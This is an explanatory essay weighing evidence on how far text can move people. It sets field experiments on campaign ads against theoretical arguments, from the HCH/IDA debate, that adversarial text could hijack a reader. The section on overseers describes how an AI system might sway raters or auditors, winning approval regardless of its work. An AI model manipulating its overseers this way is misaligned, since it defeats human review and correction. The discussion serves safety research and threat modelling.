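# Small Average Persuasion Effects and the Claim That Text Can Reliably Control People

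## Two claims about how far words can move people

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Campaigns, advertisers, charities and health agencies practise it, and social scientists have tried to measure its results since at least the 1940s. Early studies of American voters became known for finding "minimal effects", meaning that most political messages change attitudes or choices little or not at all on average. The subject has gained a new audience since AI systems began to hold persuasive conversations, because some writers on AI safety expect much larger effects from a machine that can search for the right words.

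The older claim, called the small-effects claim here, is that persuasive messages usually shift attitudes only slightly. A large body of experiments supports it. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, drew on 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people and found small average effects for every kind of advertisement and viewer they compared. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) wrote of an "emerging consensus" on the matter. There are exceptions, since Kalla and Broockman did find real effects in primaries and ballot measures, where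 voters have no party label to go by.

The control claim is that some text could reliably make its reader adopt a belief or take an action that the sender chose. It comes mostly from theoretical work, such as work on HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imagined tree of copies of one person who answer a question by passing sub-questions to further copies. The worry there is that an adversarial question could make one of the copies abandon their goals and stop answering in good faith. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes the popular version of the claim as a fear of "uber-persuasive machines", and doubts it.

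Both claims can be true. An experiment on campaign mail measures how far that mail moves voters. If it finds no average effect, that is only weak evidence against the claim that some text could control a particular reader.

### How experiments measure persuasion

A researcher cannot directly observe a message's effect on a reader, because nobody can see what the same reader would have thought without it. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a guide from a network of researchers on governance and politics, uses aspirin to explain the problem. A woman who takes an aspirin has a mild headache, but she would have had a bad one without it. The aspirin's effect is the difference between the two headaches, only one of which can be observed.

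Researchers get round this by comparing groups. Under random assignment, the equivalent of a coin flip decides who receives the message, so the two groups resemble each other on average in age, party, temper and everything else, including traits nobody recorded. Those who do not receive the message form the control group and often get something harmless instead. Coppock and colleagues showed their control group an advertisement for car insurance. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had theirs chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The average treatment effect is the mean outcome in the group that received the message minus the mean outcome in the control group.

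Most results are reported in percentage points (pp). On a scale from 0 to 100, one percentage point is one unit. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy on such a scale before and after a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long. When the persuader was a randomly recruited member of the public, average agreement ended 4.7 pp higher than after the control chat. When it was an AI system, the effect was 8.2 pp larger. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it. Percentage points can also measure a change in the share of people who do something. The advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested changed voting intentions by an average of 0.7 pp, or seven people in a thousand, which they could not distinguish from zero.

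The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out a set of numbers is. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one SD of the mean. Researchers can also use SDs to compare effects from studies that used different scales, such as a 0–100 scale and a seven-point scale. If opinions on the 0–100 scale have an SD of 25, a 1-point shift is 0.04 SD.

### One average, two audiences

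Suppose 1,000 readers, each with an opinion scored from 0 to 100, read the same message. If it moves every reader up by 1 point, the average shift is 1 point. If it instead moves 10 readers from 0 to 100 and leaves the other 990 unchanged, the total shift is 10 × 100 = 1,000 points, so the average is still 1 point.

Suppose a message moves everyone in an audience of 1,000 by 1 point on a 0–100 opinion scale, while in a second audience of the same size it moves ten people from 0 to 100 and nobody else. An experiment that reports only the average treatment effect would show 1 point for both. The standard deviation would barely distinguish them either. If opinions began with a mean of 50 and an SD of 25, the SD would stay at 25 in the first audience and fall to 24.98 in the second. Yet ten people in the second audience have completely reversed their opinions, while nobody in the first has changed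 in a way that a friend would notice.

These figures are close to real ones. Coppock and colleagues found that an advertisement moved viewers' opinion of a candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a 0–100 scale. They also looked hard for variation behind that average. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people inside and outside battleground states, so the average is unlikely to hide large, opposite shifts in those groups. They do not claim that everyone responds alike, though, and ten very susceptible people spread evenly across the parties would barely affect those comparisons. Other research does find differences between groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* notes that research on digital platforms still concentrates on averages, and cites a large field experiment in which a social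 media campaign had no average effect but mobilized particular subgroups differently.

A small average effect limits how many people a message can have completely changed the minds of. If nobody moves away from the message, an average shift of 1 point means that at most one reader in a hundred can have moved from 0 to 100. The limit is higher if some people move away from the message. The 2016 advertisements therefore almost certainly did not take over most of the people who watched them. This is evidence against the control claim, but only as it applies to those advertisements.

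### What control would take beyond a larger average

The example of the 1,000 readers distinguishes the average person from the most affected person, but the two claims also differ in other ways, including which messages they cover. Experiments on campaigns test only the messages campaigns wrote, and Kalla and Broockman note that campaigns might still develop more effective ones. Coppock and colleagues put the standard deviation of effects across their experiments at 0.07 scale points. If the true effects follow a bell curve with that spread, the best of fifty such advertisements would move opinion by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale, which is four times the average effect but still modest. That estimate applies only to choosing among advertisements made by the same sort of professional. A persuader who could try or simulate more messages, and get more feedback on each, could search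 well outside that pool. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the pool matters, since using an AI system instead of a member of the public as the persuader nearly tripled the shift, with the same scale and the same kind of control chat.

Shifting someone 13 points in one direction on one policy question is far from choosing freely what they will believe or do. The human results also come from favourable conditions, because the debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited voted on which policy stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and the other human persuaders argued the same ones. Among participants who began opposed to the stance, 48% ended up supporting it after talking with AI, against 24–34% after talking with the various groups of human persuaders. This is further from control than it sounds, because someone who starts at 45 needs to move only a few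 points to cross the middle. Changing someone's behaviour isn't control by itself either. AI raised donations to Save the Children out of a £1 bonus by 21.3 pence per person over the control conversation, but most people have no standing aim to avoid giving a few pence to a children's charity.

The stronger effect is called hijacking, which means causing a person, by an input alone, to adopt a goal or take an action that the sender chose and that goes against the person's prior aims. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. This distinction matters less in discussions of the worst case, because a sender trying to hijack someone could use whatever works, whether a sound argument, a lie, a threat or a string of apparent nonsense.

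Last, a message that works on some people may not work on a particular person. An email that fools one reader in a thousand will fool about a thousand people if it goes to a million, which may be enough for a fraudster. A sender who needs to fool one particular reader has only a one-in-a-thousand chance. Repeating a message may or may not help. If every reader had an independent 1% chance of giving way at each attempt, a hundred attempts would succeed with a given reader about 63% of the time. But if 1% of readers always give way and the rest never do, repetition does not raise the success rate above 1%. A single experiment in which each person reads the message once cannot distinguish these cases.

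Finding persuadable people is a separate skill from persuading them. Kalla and Broockman report that the canvassing organization Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 election to learn which voters were persuadable. In one state, using the results to decide whom to visit yielded 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polling, experience and intuition. That gain is large by the standards of the field, but it came from choosing whom to talk to, which a sender who must persuade one particular person cannot do.

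Let Δ(i, m) be the change that message m causes in person i, on whatever outcome the sender cares about.

- Average-case manipulability is the mean of Δ(i, m) over people and over the messages that persuaders ordinarily send.
- Worst-case manipulability is the most that the best-chosen input could change a given person's beliefs, values or actions: the largest value of Δ(i, m) over every m that the person could receive.
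- A method of persuasion or hijacking is reliable if it works on most people, or on a person named in advance, with high probability. Working on someone somewhere does not count.

The control claim is that text can reliably hijack people. The text can differ for each reader, but the sender must be able to find it. Some text might be able to strongly manipulate a person, yet be too hard to find among the astronomically many that do nothing. Much of the disagreement about the control claim is about how hard such texts are to find.

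### Why the worst case matters for overseers

An overseer is a person whose judgment trains, checks or corrects an AI system. Developers commonly have people rate a system's answers, train the system toward the answers that score well, and have people review its work for errors or misconduct. Both practices assume that the reviewer's verdict depends on the quality of the work. If some text could control that verdict, a system that produced it would win approval regardless of its work. A second reviewer would help only if the text didn't also work on them. A small average effect across a population is not very reassuring, because the overseers may be a handful of particular people. Simon's main reason for calm is that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, but an overseer's job is to read the system's output. Persuasive effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues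 retested participants five to ten months later, an AI effect of 12.9 percentage points had shrunk to 1.9. This fading may not protect oversight, because an approval takes a minute and nobody may revisit it.

A dishonest system would also need less than control to get past a reviewer. If a reviewer approves everything they rate above 50, a 10-point push wins approval for everything they would have rated from 41 to 50. Ordinary persuasion could therefore weaken a check in borderline cases, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the judgments of people who audit AI systems among those that a misaligned system might sway. Their participants were online volunteers giving opinions on public policy, so it is unclear how far the result applies to trained reviewers with time to check.

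The evidence on how far words can move people comes from very different kinds of research, few of which measure anything close to the worst case.

| Kind of evidence | Quantity it measures | Where it bears |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical arguments | None; they offer reasons to expect high or low manipulability | Worst case |
| Field experiments on campaigns and advertising | Average treatment effect of messages that campaigns and firms really send | Average case |
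| Controlled chatbot experiments | Average shift in an attitude or action after a conversation, against a control group | Average case |
| Persuasive AI in everyday use | Average shift when people meet the AI outside a paid study | Average case |
| Phishing and fraud tests | Share of people who take one harmful step, such as clicking a link | A specific action, by someone in a crowd |
| False-memory studies | Share of participants who come to report an event that never happened | A specific belief, in some participants |
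| Cults, prisoners of war and coercive persuasion | How many people convert or comply under long pressure | Extreme change, but not from text alone |
| Reports of delusions after long chatbot conversations | Severe change in particular people, with no rate | Most affected people |
| Experiments that search for misleading inputs | How often the best inputs that a search finds lead people into error | Closest to the worst case, as a lower bound |

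## The argument that some text could take over a reader

Much of the case for the control claim comes from a debate about iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a plan for building safe AI that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed. Developers first train a model to imitate how a person they trust answers questions. They then give that person copies of the model as assistants, a step called amplification. If someone asks whether a certain event helped cause the Great Depression, the person can now pass on smaller questions, such as when the event happened, and build a better answer from the replies. Next comes distillation, in which the developers train a new model on these better answers. They give the person copies of the new model and repeat the process.

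HCH is the tree that this process would approach if it ran forever and every imitation were perfect. Each copy of the person works for perhaps a few hours, but the tree could do many careers' worth of research on one question. It looks safe because the same trusted person takes every step, so the tree's work should serve that person's goals.

That reassurance disappears if some question would change what the person wants. Christiano, in *Universality and security amplification*, defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop cooperating, and he distinguishes attacks from bad luck. If he felt an urge to wreck everything on one day in a million, a large group of his copies could cope, because it would rarely contain more than one such member at a time. But if a clever argument could convince him to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies would produce ten saboteurs,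 and one may be enough to do damage. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, warn in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that a single adversarial question could "infect" the rest of the tree through its answers.

### The argument and its premises

The fullest version of the argument dates from 2022, when a doctoral student in philosophy set it out in an essay on HCH. It has four premises:

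1. Texts can change people's goals. Ideological writing has led people to drop their old aims and take up demanding new ones.
2. Nobody designed the human brain to be secure against hostile input. It came out of natural selection, which is a messy process.
3. Possible texts vastly outnumber the ones that people have read, so it would be remarkable if humanity had already met the most powerful of them.
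4. A system with enough computing power could reach the rare texts that work, either by accident or because some process inside it is looking for them.

The student concluded that HCH could plausibly run into adversarial questions, but that designers could manage the problem. The essay covers three classes of adversarial question: ideological arguments, credible threats, and strings that turn up when someone in the tree runs an unconstrained search. The evidence is much stronger for ideological arguments than for the other two. Ideologies have converted millions of people, while nobody is known to have encountered a threat or a string of the kind the essay describes.

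### Ideological arguments

The historical record shows that words can contribute to a complete change of goals, but it is weaker evidence that words alone can cause one. People usually meet an ideology through friends or a movement, and the movement then gives them company and status and puts pressure on them for years. The same is true of conversion to cults. People also choose what to read, so many of those "converted" by a manifesto probably already agreed with part of it before they opened it.

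The people converted by famous manifestos are also weak evidence about the reader in HCH. A famous manifesto has millions of readers, most of whom it doesn't convert, while HCH has one reader, copied many times, who reads an enormous number of texts. The developers could pick somebody who has read many manifestos over the years without joining anything. However, a tree that works through a billion questions gives that person a billion chances to fail. The student thought that choosing the person carefully, having them work in a serious frame of mind, and warning them to expect attempts on their values would remove most of the danger from ideological arguments. That seems right for arguments already in circulation, but it is less clear for new ones, because a person's record only covers arguments they have met.

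Ideologies have mostly spread through books and speeches, and if questions in the tree are as short as a tweet, it is also hard to see how one could convey a whole worldview. One reader of the essay objected that the opening message would only need to make someone curious enough to ask a question whose answer continues the conversion.

### Credible threats

In an example of the second, stranger class, a researcher in the tree uses an automated theorem prover to check a model of the world, and it returns a valid proof that many simulated copies of the researcher will suffer endless torture unless the researcher obeys an instruction. The researcher looks for a mistake and finds none. The student considered this more worrying than ideology because it might move even a calm, reflective person who was on guard.

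The example depends heavily on the word "proof". A proof only shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which here would have to include claims about who runs such simulations and how they behave. A reader could check every line and still doubt those claims. Someone could also decide in advance never to give in to such threats, which would leave little reason to make them. Either defence might fail for a frightened person, and a threat can work even if the argument behind it is unsound. Still, no one has yet met a convincing argument of this kind, and the case for worrying is only that one such text among all possible texts would be enough.

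### Brains that nobody designed

The main support for the premise about the brain is a comparison with machine learning. Image classifiers that perform well on ordinary pictures fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. He worries as much about well-meaning AI systems as about hostile ones. An AI that sincerely tries to find out what people most want could in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values, and might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

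According to the FAR.AI researchers, no machine learning system that solves a non-trivial problem has ever withstood a well-resourced attack. They trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version, even though KataGo plays better than any human. The same exploit also worked on two other Go programs. Similarly, an attacker might develop a text on a simulated reader and then use it on a real one. The researchers raise the possibility that humans also have adversarial examples, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can inspect a brain the way one can inspect a program.

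There are two reasons to discount the comparison with adversarial examples. First, people can check a quick impression against slower reasoning and often notice when the two disagree, though both can be wrong in the same direction. Second, and more importantly, most adversarial examples cause errors without changing a system's goals. KataGo misjudged positions and lost, but it never began trying to lose. A classifier that mistakes one animal for another hasn't adopted the attacker's aims either. The comparison therefore gives fairly good grounds for expecting that some input would lead any given person into a mistaken judgment, which may be enough to make an overseer fail, but much weaker grounds for expecting an input that would replace their goals.

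### How many texts there are, and how to find one

There are 27²⁸⁰, or about 10⁴⁰¹, possible 280-character messages made only of the 26 letters and a space. Almost all of them are gibberish. The student thought it plausible that many would nonetheless rewire a reader, as a flashing light can set off an epileptic fit without meaning anything.

The huge number of possible strings doesn't show that any of them would take over a reader, because nobody knows what fraction would work, and that fraction could be so small that none do. Even if some would, that doesn't mean anyone could find them. If 10³⁵⁰ of these strings would hijack a particular reader, that would still be only about one string in 10⁵¹. A machine that had tested a billion random strings every second since the Big Bang would have had roughly one chance in 10²⁴ of finding one.

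Short, ordinary sentences make up a far smaller space. Six words from a vocabulary of 1,000 give 1,000⁶ = 10¹⁸ sequences. Testing them on one reader at one a second would take about 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. A billion accurate simulations of that reader, run in parallel at the same rate, would take about 30 years. Even a brute-force search could therefore become feasible with enough computing power and a faithful simulation, though the simulation may be harder to get.

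A clever search method shortens the search much more than extra computing power does. Guessing a 280-character password from a 27-character alphabet could take up to 10⁴⁰¹ tries if the only feedback is "right" or "wrong". If each try also shows how many characters are correct, a guesser can work through the positions one at a time and finish in at most 27 × 280 = 7,560 tries. The argument depends on whether human readers give similar partial feedback. They do in ordinary persuasion, where a persuader can see from a 3-point change in opinion which direction to take. It's unclear whether they would during an attempt to take over their minds, because a text that is nearly right might have no visible effect, or might alarm the reader and end the conversation.

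Christiano tried to estimate how hard it would be to find an attack on a thoughtful researcher who has heard about all the known dangers. He asked how many questions one would have to draw at random, by any method that isn't deliberately malicious, before finding one. He would feel "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and did not know where between them the danger would begin. The lower figure could be tested. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds in a normal working week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. He guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random drawing would, so those 2 million questions would count as 20 million to 2 billion random ones. His thresholds and this guess are intuitions. The thresholds differ by a factor of 10²², and the 10¹⁸ six-word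 sequences fall near the middle of that range.

Human history provides a rough check on whether a short text could take over readers. If the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived each heard 1,000 sentences a day for 50 years, they heard about 2 × 10¹⁸ sentences in total, many of them repeats. A short sentence that reliably made strangers abandon their goals would have been hard to miss. This doesn't rule out sentences that would work on only one person, or ones that nobody would think of saying.

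### Self-reinforcing ideas and wary readers

Another reply to the 2022 essay accepted that HCH could go wrong but rejected adversarial examples as the model for it. Adversarial examples are almost impossible to rule out, but they rarely matter unless a powerful adversary is looking for one. The commenter proposed thinking instead about attractors, the states that a dynamical system tends to settle into. In a tree of people passing messages, the ideas to worry about would be those that people like to repeat and that they correct when they receive a slightly garbled version. A brainwashing pattern of flashing lights would be a terrible attractor, because it works only if every detail is exact and its victims could not reproduce it, whereas a grievance or a flattering theory easily survives retelling.

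The student largely accepted this, and it does seem the better account of a closed group. It agrees with Christiano's concern that a large group may select for patterns of behaviour that spread well, whatever their other effects. It also places the danger less in strange strings and more in ideas that look like exaggerated human nature, which makes the ideological class more important than the essay allowed. It is less relevant to the control claim about a single overseer, where nothing needs to spread.

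The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier make a more general objection. They argue that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them. Their reasoning is that speakers often gain by misleading listeners, and if listeners had believed everything, speakers would have exploited them until listening stopped being worthwhile. Since people still communicate, they must have ways of checking claims against what they already believe and of judging whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. On this view, readers reject surprising messages by default, and mass persuasion mostly fails because people are hard to fool. The small effects in the campaign experiments fit this view well.

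People's evolved wariness of what others tell them is a good reason to doubt that the brain is as open to hostile input as an undefended computer. But this wariness evolved against human speakers, who could try only a handful of messages on each listener and had to live with the listener's resentment afterwards. It may do little against a text whose author first tested a million drafts on a simulation. Wariness also makes readers reject claims that look implausible or come from a dubious source, so it is weakest against a wrong argument that looks sound and comes from a source the reader has learned to trust. An overseer who has worked with an AI system for months may be in that position.

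### Adversaries outside the tree

The student's preferred defence was to keep the tree's thinking human. People have not produced many hijacking texts in history, so human thought seems to be an inefficient way of finding them. If nobody in the tree runs a search unlike human thought, such as testing all possible strings, people in the tree should rarely encounter one.

A critic pointed out that someone else, such as a rival AI, could search for a message that seems harmless but leads one part of HCH to write an adversarial question to another. The student conceded that the essay had assumed a world in which no AI-assisted adversary could send messages into the tree. This is a large concession, since experiments that optimize inputs against people already exist on a small scale.

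Dai gives a reason to expect the attacker to have the easier job. An attacker can optimize against a clear test, which is whether the target has accepted the new values or started acting to the attacker's benefit. A defender has no such test, because nobody knows how to distinguish manipulation from useful information. In a world with many AI systems that serve different owners, each owner would also have an incentive to use theirs to manipulate other people's values, even if the victims lost more than the owner gained. Cutting off all outside contact would protect a person, but Dai thinks it would badly damage their moral development.

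The asymmetry is plausible, and it would make the search easier than the string counts suggest, but it doesn't show that the search would succeed. An attacker with a clear test still needs a reader whom text can fully control, and must run the test on that reader or on a good enough copy.

### Protections and what they cost

Christiano's main answer to attacks is security amplification, which combines many people into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. He measures a question's complexity by how unlikely it is to come up at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that the random drawing described above produces question Q, its complexity is k(Q) = −log µ(Q). A question with a one-in-a-million chance has a complexity of about 20 bits. The simplest attack on one person has complexity k_A, and k₀ is the level below which people can no longer split a question into simpler ones.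 The plan requires k₀ to be lower than k_A. The group can then break any question as complex as an attack into pieces too simple to be attacks, so the simplest attack on the group has to be more complex than the simplest attack on a person. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

Splitting a question works only if the pieces are simpler than the whole. Christiano argues that they are, because many questions lead to the same sub-question, as many questions about history lead to "when did this happen?". He counts a question as simpler the more likely it is to be drawn at random, and he assumes that half of all draws pick a question and then one of its sub-questions. If each question has N sub-questions, the probability of drawing sub-question Q′ is at least the sum of its parents' probabilities divided by 2N. Q′ is therefore simpler than any parent that makes up less than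 1/(2N) of that sum. With 16 sub-questions per question, a sub-question has to discard about 5 bits of information about where it came from to be simpler than its parents. Christiano expected that this definition of complexity would need to be replaced with a better one. He has also written that meta-execution, his procedure for splitting questions so that nobody sees the whole, can't amplify security on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

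In practice, the idea limits the length of messages between people in the tree. The 2022 essay credits Christiano, via William Saunders, with the view that only about six common English words are guaranteed to be safe. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) translates Christiano's range of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ into 2 to 7 arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or 10 to 38 words of typical English, which is more predictable. A developer who wanted to stay near the safe end would have to limit each message to a phrase.

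Limiting how much each person sees greatly reduces what the system can do. Christiano accepts that a tree of people that translates French without letting anyone see a whole sentence will translate badly, and that after enough rounds its members may know no French and can only recommend a dictionary. Saunders observes that if there is a finite list of possible messages, a table of each person's responses could replace that person, so anyone who believes in the scheme must believe that a large enough arrangement of these tables can do research. Working this out made him more nervous about the plan. Some evidence is more hopeful. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about the contents of an image by making ever simpler claims, until they disagreed about a single pixel and the judge could look at it. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily. But the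 method would struggle with two similar faces that people can tell apart without being able to say how.

The essay adds two more protections:

- **Rules on which questions to refuse.** The trusted person would follow a rulebook that forbids unconstrained searches and allows the reply that a question is unsafe to answer, for instance on politics or decision theory. This gives up the tree's help on moral and political questions, which may be some of the most important ones. A rival could also pose a decision-theoretic problem that people would then have to face unaided. And a model trained on someone who always followed the rulebook has seen no examples of when to overrule it, so its behaviour in a case with strong reasons to do so is hard to predict.
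- **Mutual checking.** Extra copies of the person would read what other copies had written and remove those who showed signs of hostile intent. This roughly doubles the computing cost. It also means that the checkers may read whatever corrupted the first copy, and they have the same weaknesses. Saunders suggested having AI assistants debate whether a question is too manipulative to show anyone, but a debater wins by convincing the judge, so the judge becomes the next target.

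A group of different people with research tools might be more robust than copies of one person, and a real version of IDA would probably use such a group anyway. The FAR.AI researchers also see an advantage in the design because each copy wants to avoid questions that would make its helpers fail, whereas a system rewarded for high ratings has an incentive to find its rater's weak points. They judged the incentive to exploit weaknesses low for IDA but the ability to do so high, because the copies know themselves well, and rated the overall risk medium.

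Each of these measures makes the tree slower, more expensive or less capable. The student expected modified HCH to perform much worse than competing systems, so developers could not be relied on to choose it. Most overseers would then work without short messages or a rulebook and read whatever their AI systems wrote at full length.

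## Field experiments on political campaigns and advertising

In a field experiment, researchers randomly decide which people a real campaign or firm will contact, then compare how the two groups vote, buy or answer a survey. People receive the message in their ordinary lives, usually without knowing that anyone is studying it. Much of the evidence for the claim that average persuasion effects are small comes from these experiments. The rest comes from survey experiments, in which volunteers watch real advertisements and answer questions straight afterwards.

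### What campaign contact does to votes

Kalla and Broockman tried to collect every public study that credibly estimated how campaign contact changes Americans' votes. They circulated a list of known studies on academic mailing lists and asked most of the studies' authors what was missing. They found 40 studies of mail, phone calls, doorstep visits, television, online advertisements and leaflets. Most used random assignment, and the others used natural comparisons that approximate it. They converted each result into percentage points of the vote, or used candidate approval where a study had asked only about that. They excluded effects on subgroups that researchers had picked after the fact.

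Kalla and Broockman found that contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true averages that fit the data) of −0.29 to 0.55. They translate this into one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Many of the studies relied on survey answers, but the experiments that randomized whole precincts and used actual vote counts averaged −0.02 points, so unreliable survey answers don't explain the result.

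The evidence on phone calls and doorstep conversations was poor. This gap mattered because personal contact works best at getting people to vote and might also work best at persuading them. Eight earlier studies of personal contact near an election found an average effect of −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7, too imprecise to rule out a modest gain. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies with Working America in 2015 and 2016, seven of them randomized.

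Working America first recruited voters by post for an online survey with dozens of questions on politics, society and culture, so that people would be less likely to connect the survey with a later visit. Canvassers then visited those who enrolled. Anyone who answered the door heard the same introduction and then either a persuasive script or a placebo message, so both groups contained only people who had answered. In the persuasive script, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then explained the candidates' records on it. Follow-up surveys asked people how they would vote and what they thought of each candidate, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

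In the four randomized experiments that measured opinions within two months of the 2016 election, the pooled effect was −0.005 SD, or about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, with a standard error of about one point. Adding the new studies to the earlier ones on personal contact gave an average of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Working America's canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary and raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016, so poor canvassing alone does not explain the small effects.

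These experiments measure what one extra contact adds to everything else a voter hears. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many effects too small to detect could add up over a whole campaign.

### Where persuasion worked

Campaign contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 points in ballot measures, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. In primaries the average was 4.5 points, but the seven estimates vary widely and the interval includes zero.

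Contact also worked in general elections when it came early and researchers measured the result immediately. Kalla and Broockman found four studies, two of them their own, that followed such effects over time. The table gives the studies' estimates in percentage points, and only those in the first column of results are clearly different from zero.

| Type of contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured again later | Contact close to the election |
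|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Rick Perry's campaign for governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not measured |

The effect of the television advertisements disappeared within a week. A campaign that tested its messages in the spring could easily conclude that they were powerful, even though the same messages would have no effect in October.

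Three studies did find significant effects near a general election, and all three involved careful targeting. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and sent mail only to those who called themselves pro-choice. Many of them did not realize that the Republican incumbent was not consistently pro-choice. The mail corrected this belief and shifted their votes by 3.9 points.

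In North Carolina, Working America's canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that banned transgender people from using bathrooms for the gender they identified with. Black voters seemed to move toward the Democratic candidate and white voters away from him. The organization had not expected this and removed many white voters from its list. In Ohio, it used its early experiments to choose whom to visit, and its later visits moved the presidential vote by about 2.75 points. The Ohio estimate is weaker evidence because it compares changes in opinion among voters whom canvassers did and did not reach, without random assignment.

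Kalla and Broockman warn that all three results could be flukes. If they are real, the North Carolina flyers matter most to the question of averages, because the average effect hid reactions in opposite directions. But these were still shifts of a few points. The Oregon mail worked by telling voters something true about a candidate that mattered to them, which is nearly the opposite of controlling them.

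### How much one message differs from another

Coppock and colleagues ran 59 experiments on 2016 presidential advertisements over 29 weeks, using the same design throughout. Participants watched one campaign advertisement, two, or a car insurance advertisement for comparison. Attack advertisements were about as effective as positive ones, and advertisements from outside groups were no more effective than those from the candidates. They tested seven of the advertisements in more than one week, and each had about the same effect each time.

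The 59 results also show how a misleading literature could arise. The biggest effect in the intended direction was 0.43 on the five-point scale, or about 11 points out of 100, according to a correction, *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*. Another, from early May, was nearly 0.5 in the opposite direction. Each week's sample had only 1,000 or 2,000 people divided among several groups, so the most extreme results probably owe a lot to chance. If journals had published only the few statistically significant results, readers would have seen a handful of large effects and invented reasons for them.

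*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) gives a better estimate of how messages differ because it draws on a much larger collection of experiments. It analyses 146 survey experiments that American campaigns commissioned from the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 video advertisements and about half a million respondents. The collection includes every relevant experiment, whether or not it found an effect. All the advertisements supported Democrats or attacked Republicans, and the surveys measured opinions immediately after respondents watched them. Four of the researchers have a financial interest in Swayable.

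| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | SD of true effects between advertisements (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly congressional and state races | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, races below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential race | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The second column excludes variation from chance in small samples. Its figures are on average about half the size of those in the first, so an advertisement that is 50% better than average is quite ordinary. That relative difference is large, but the average effect is very small.

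These numbers give a rough estimate of how much a persuader could gain by searching for better messages. If the effects of presidential advertisements follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.85 points and an SD of 0.34, the best of 300 advertisements would move viewers by about 1.8 points, and the best of a million by about 2.5. Drawing more messages from the same pool therefore increases the best effect very slowly, even if tests always identify the winner. But nobody has tested a million advertisements, and the bell curve may not hold that far out. The estimate also doesn't cover a persuader who uses the results of each test to write the next message.

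Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code each advertisement's tone, messenger, emotional appeal, use of facts and other features to find out what makes an advertisement persuasive. Only one of 39 comparisons across elections gave a consistent and significant result. "Pushier" advertisements improved opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but this did not hold for vote choice. They concluded that campaigns have to test their advertisements, because general theories don't predict which will work. In their simulation, a campaign with $5 million gains about 15,000 votes by testing first, on top of the 25,000 that the money would otherwise buy. This assumes that every advertisement's effect shrinks by the same proportion from the survey to real life, which no one has checked.

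The failure to predict which advertisements will work matters more to the claim that text can reliably control people than the small average effects do. If there is no general method for ordinary persuasion, a persuader can't work out a controlling text from first principles and would need feedback from the reader or from an accurate simulation. Needing feedback makes secret or one-shot attempts harder, but it is less of an obstacle for a system that talks to the same person every day.

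Effects outside surveys are generally even smaller. In a 2022 field experiment, Coppock and colleagues randomized digital advertisements shown more than 1.1 million times and measured the Democratic vote share in each precinct. Their estimate of the effect was small and precise.

### Selling things

Television advertising for packaged consumer goods typically has a small effect on sales, although companies have more money than campaigns and can count what people buy. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated the advertising elasticity of 288 brands, which is the percentage change in current and future sales that results from a 1% increase in advertising. The median was 0.014 and the mean was 0.023. For the median brand, doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1%.

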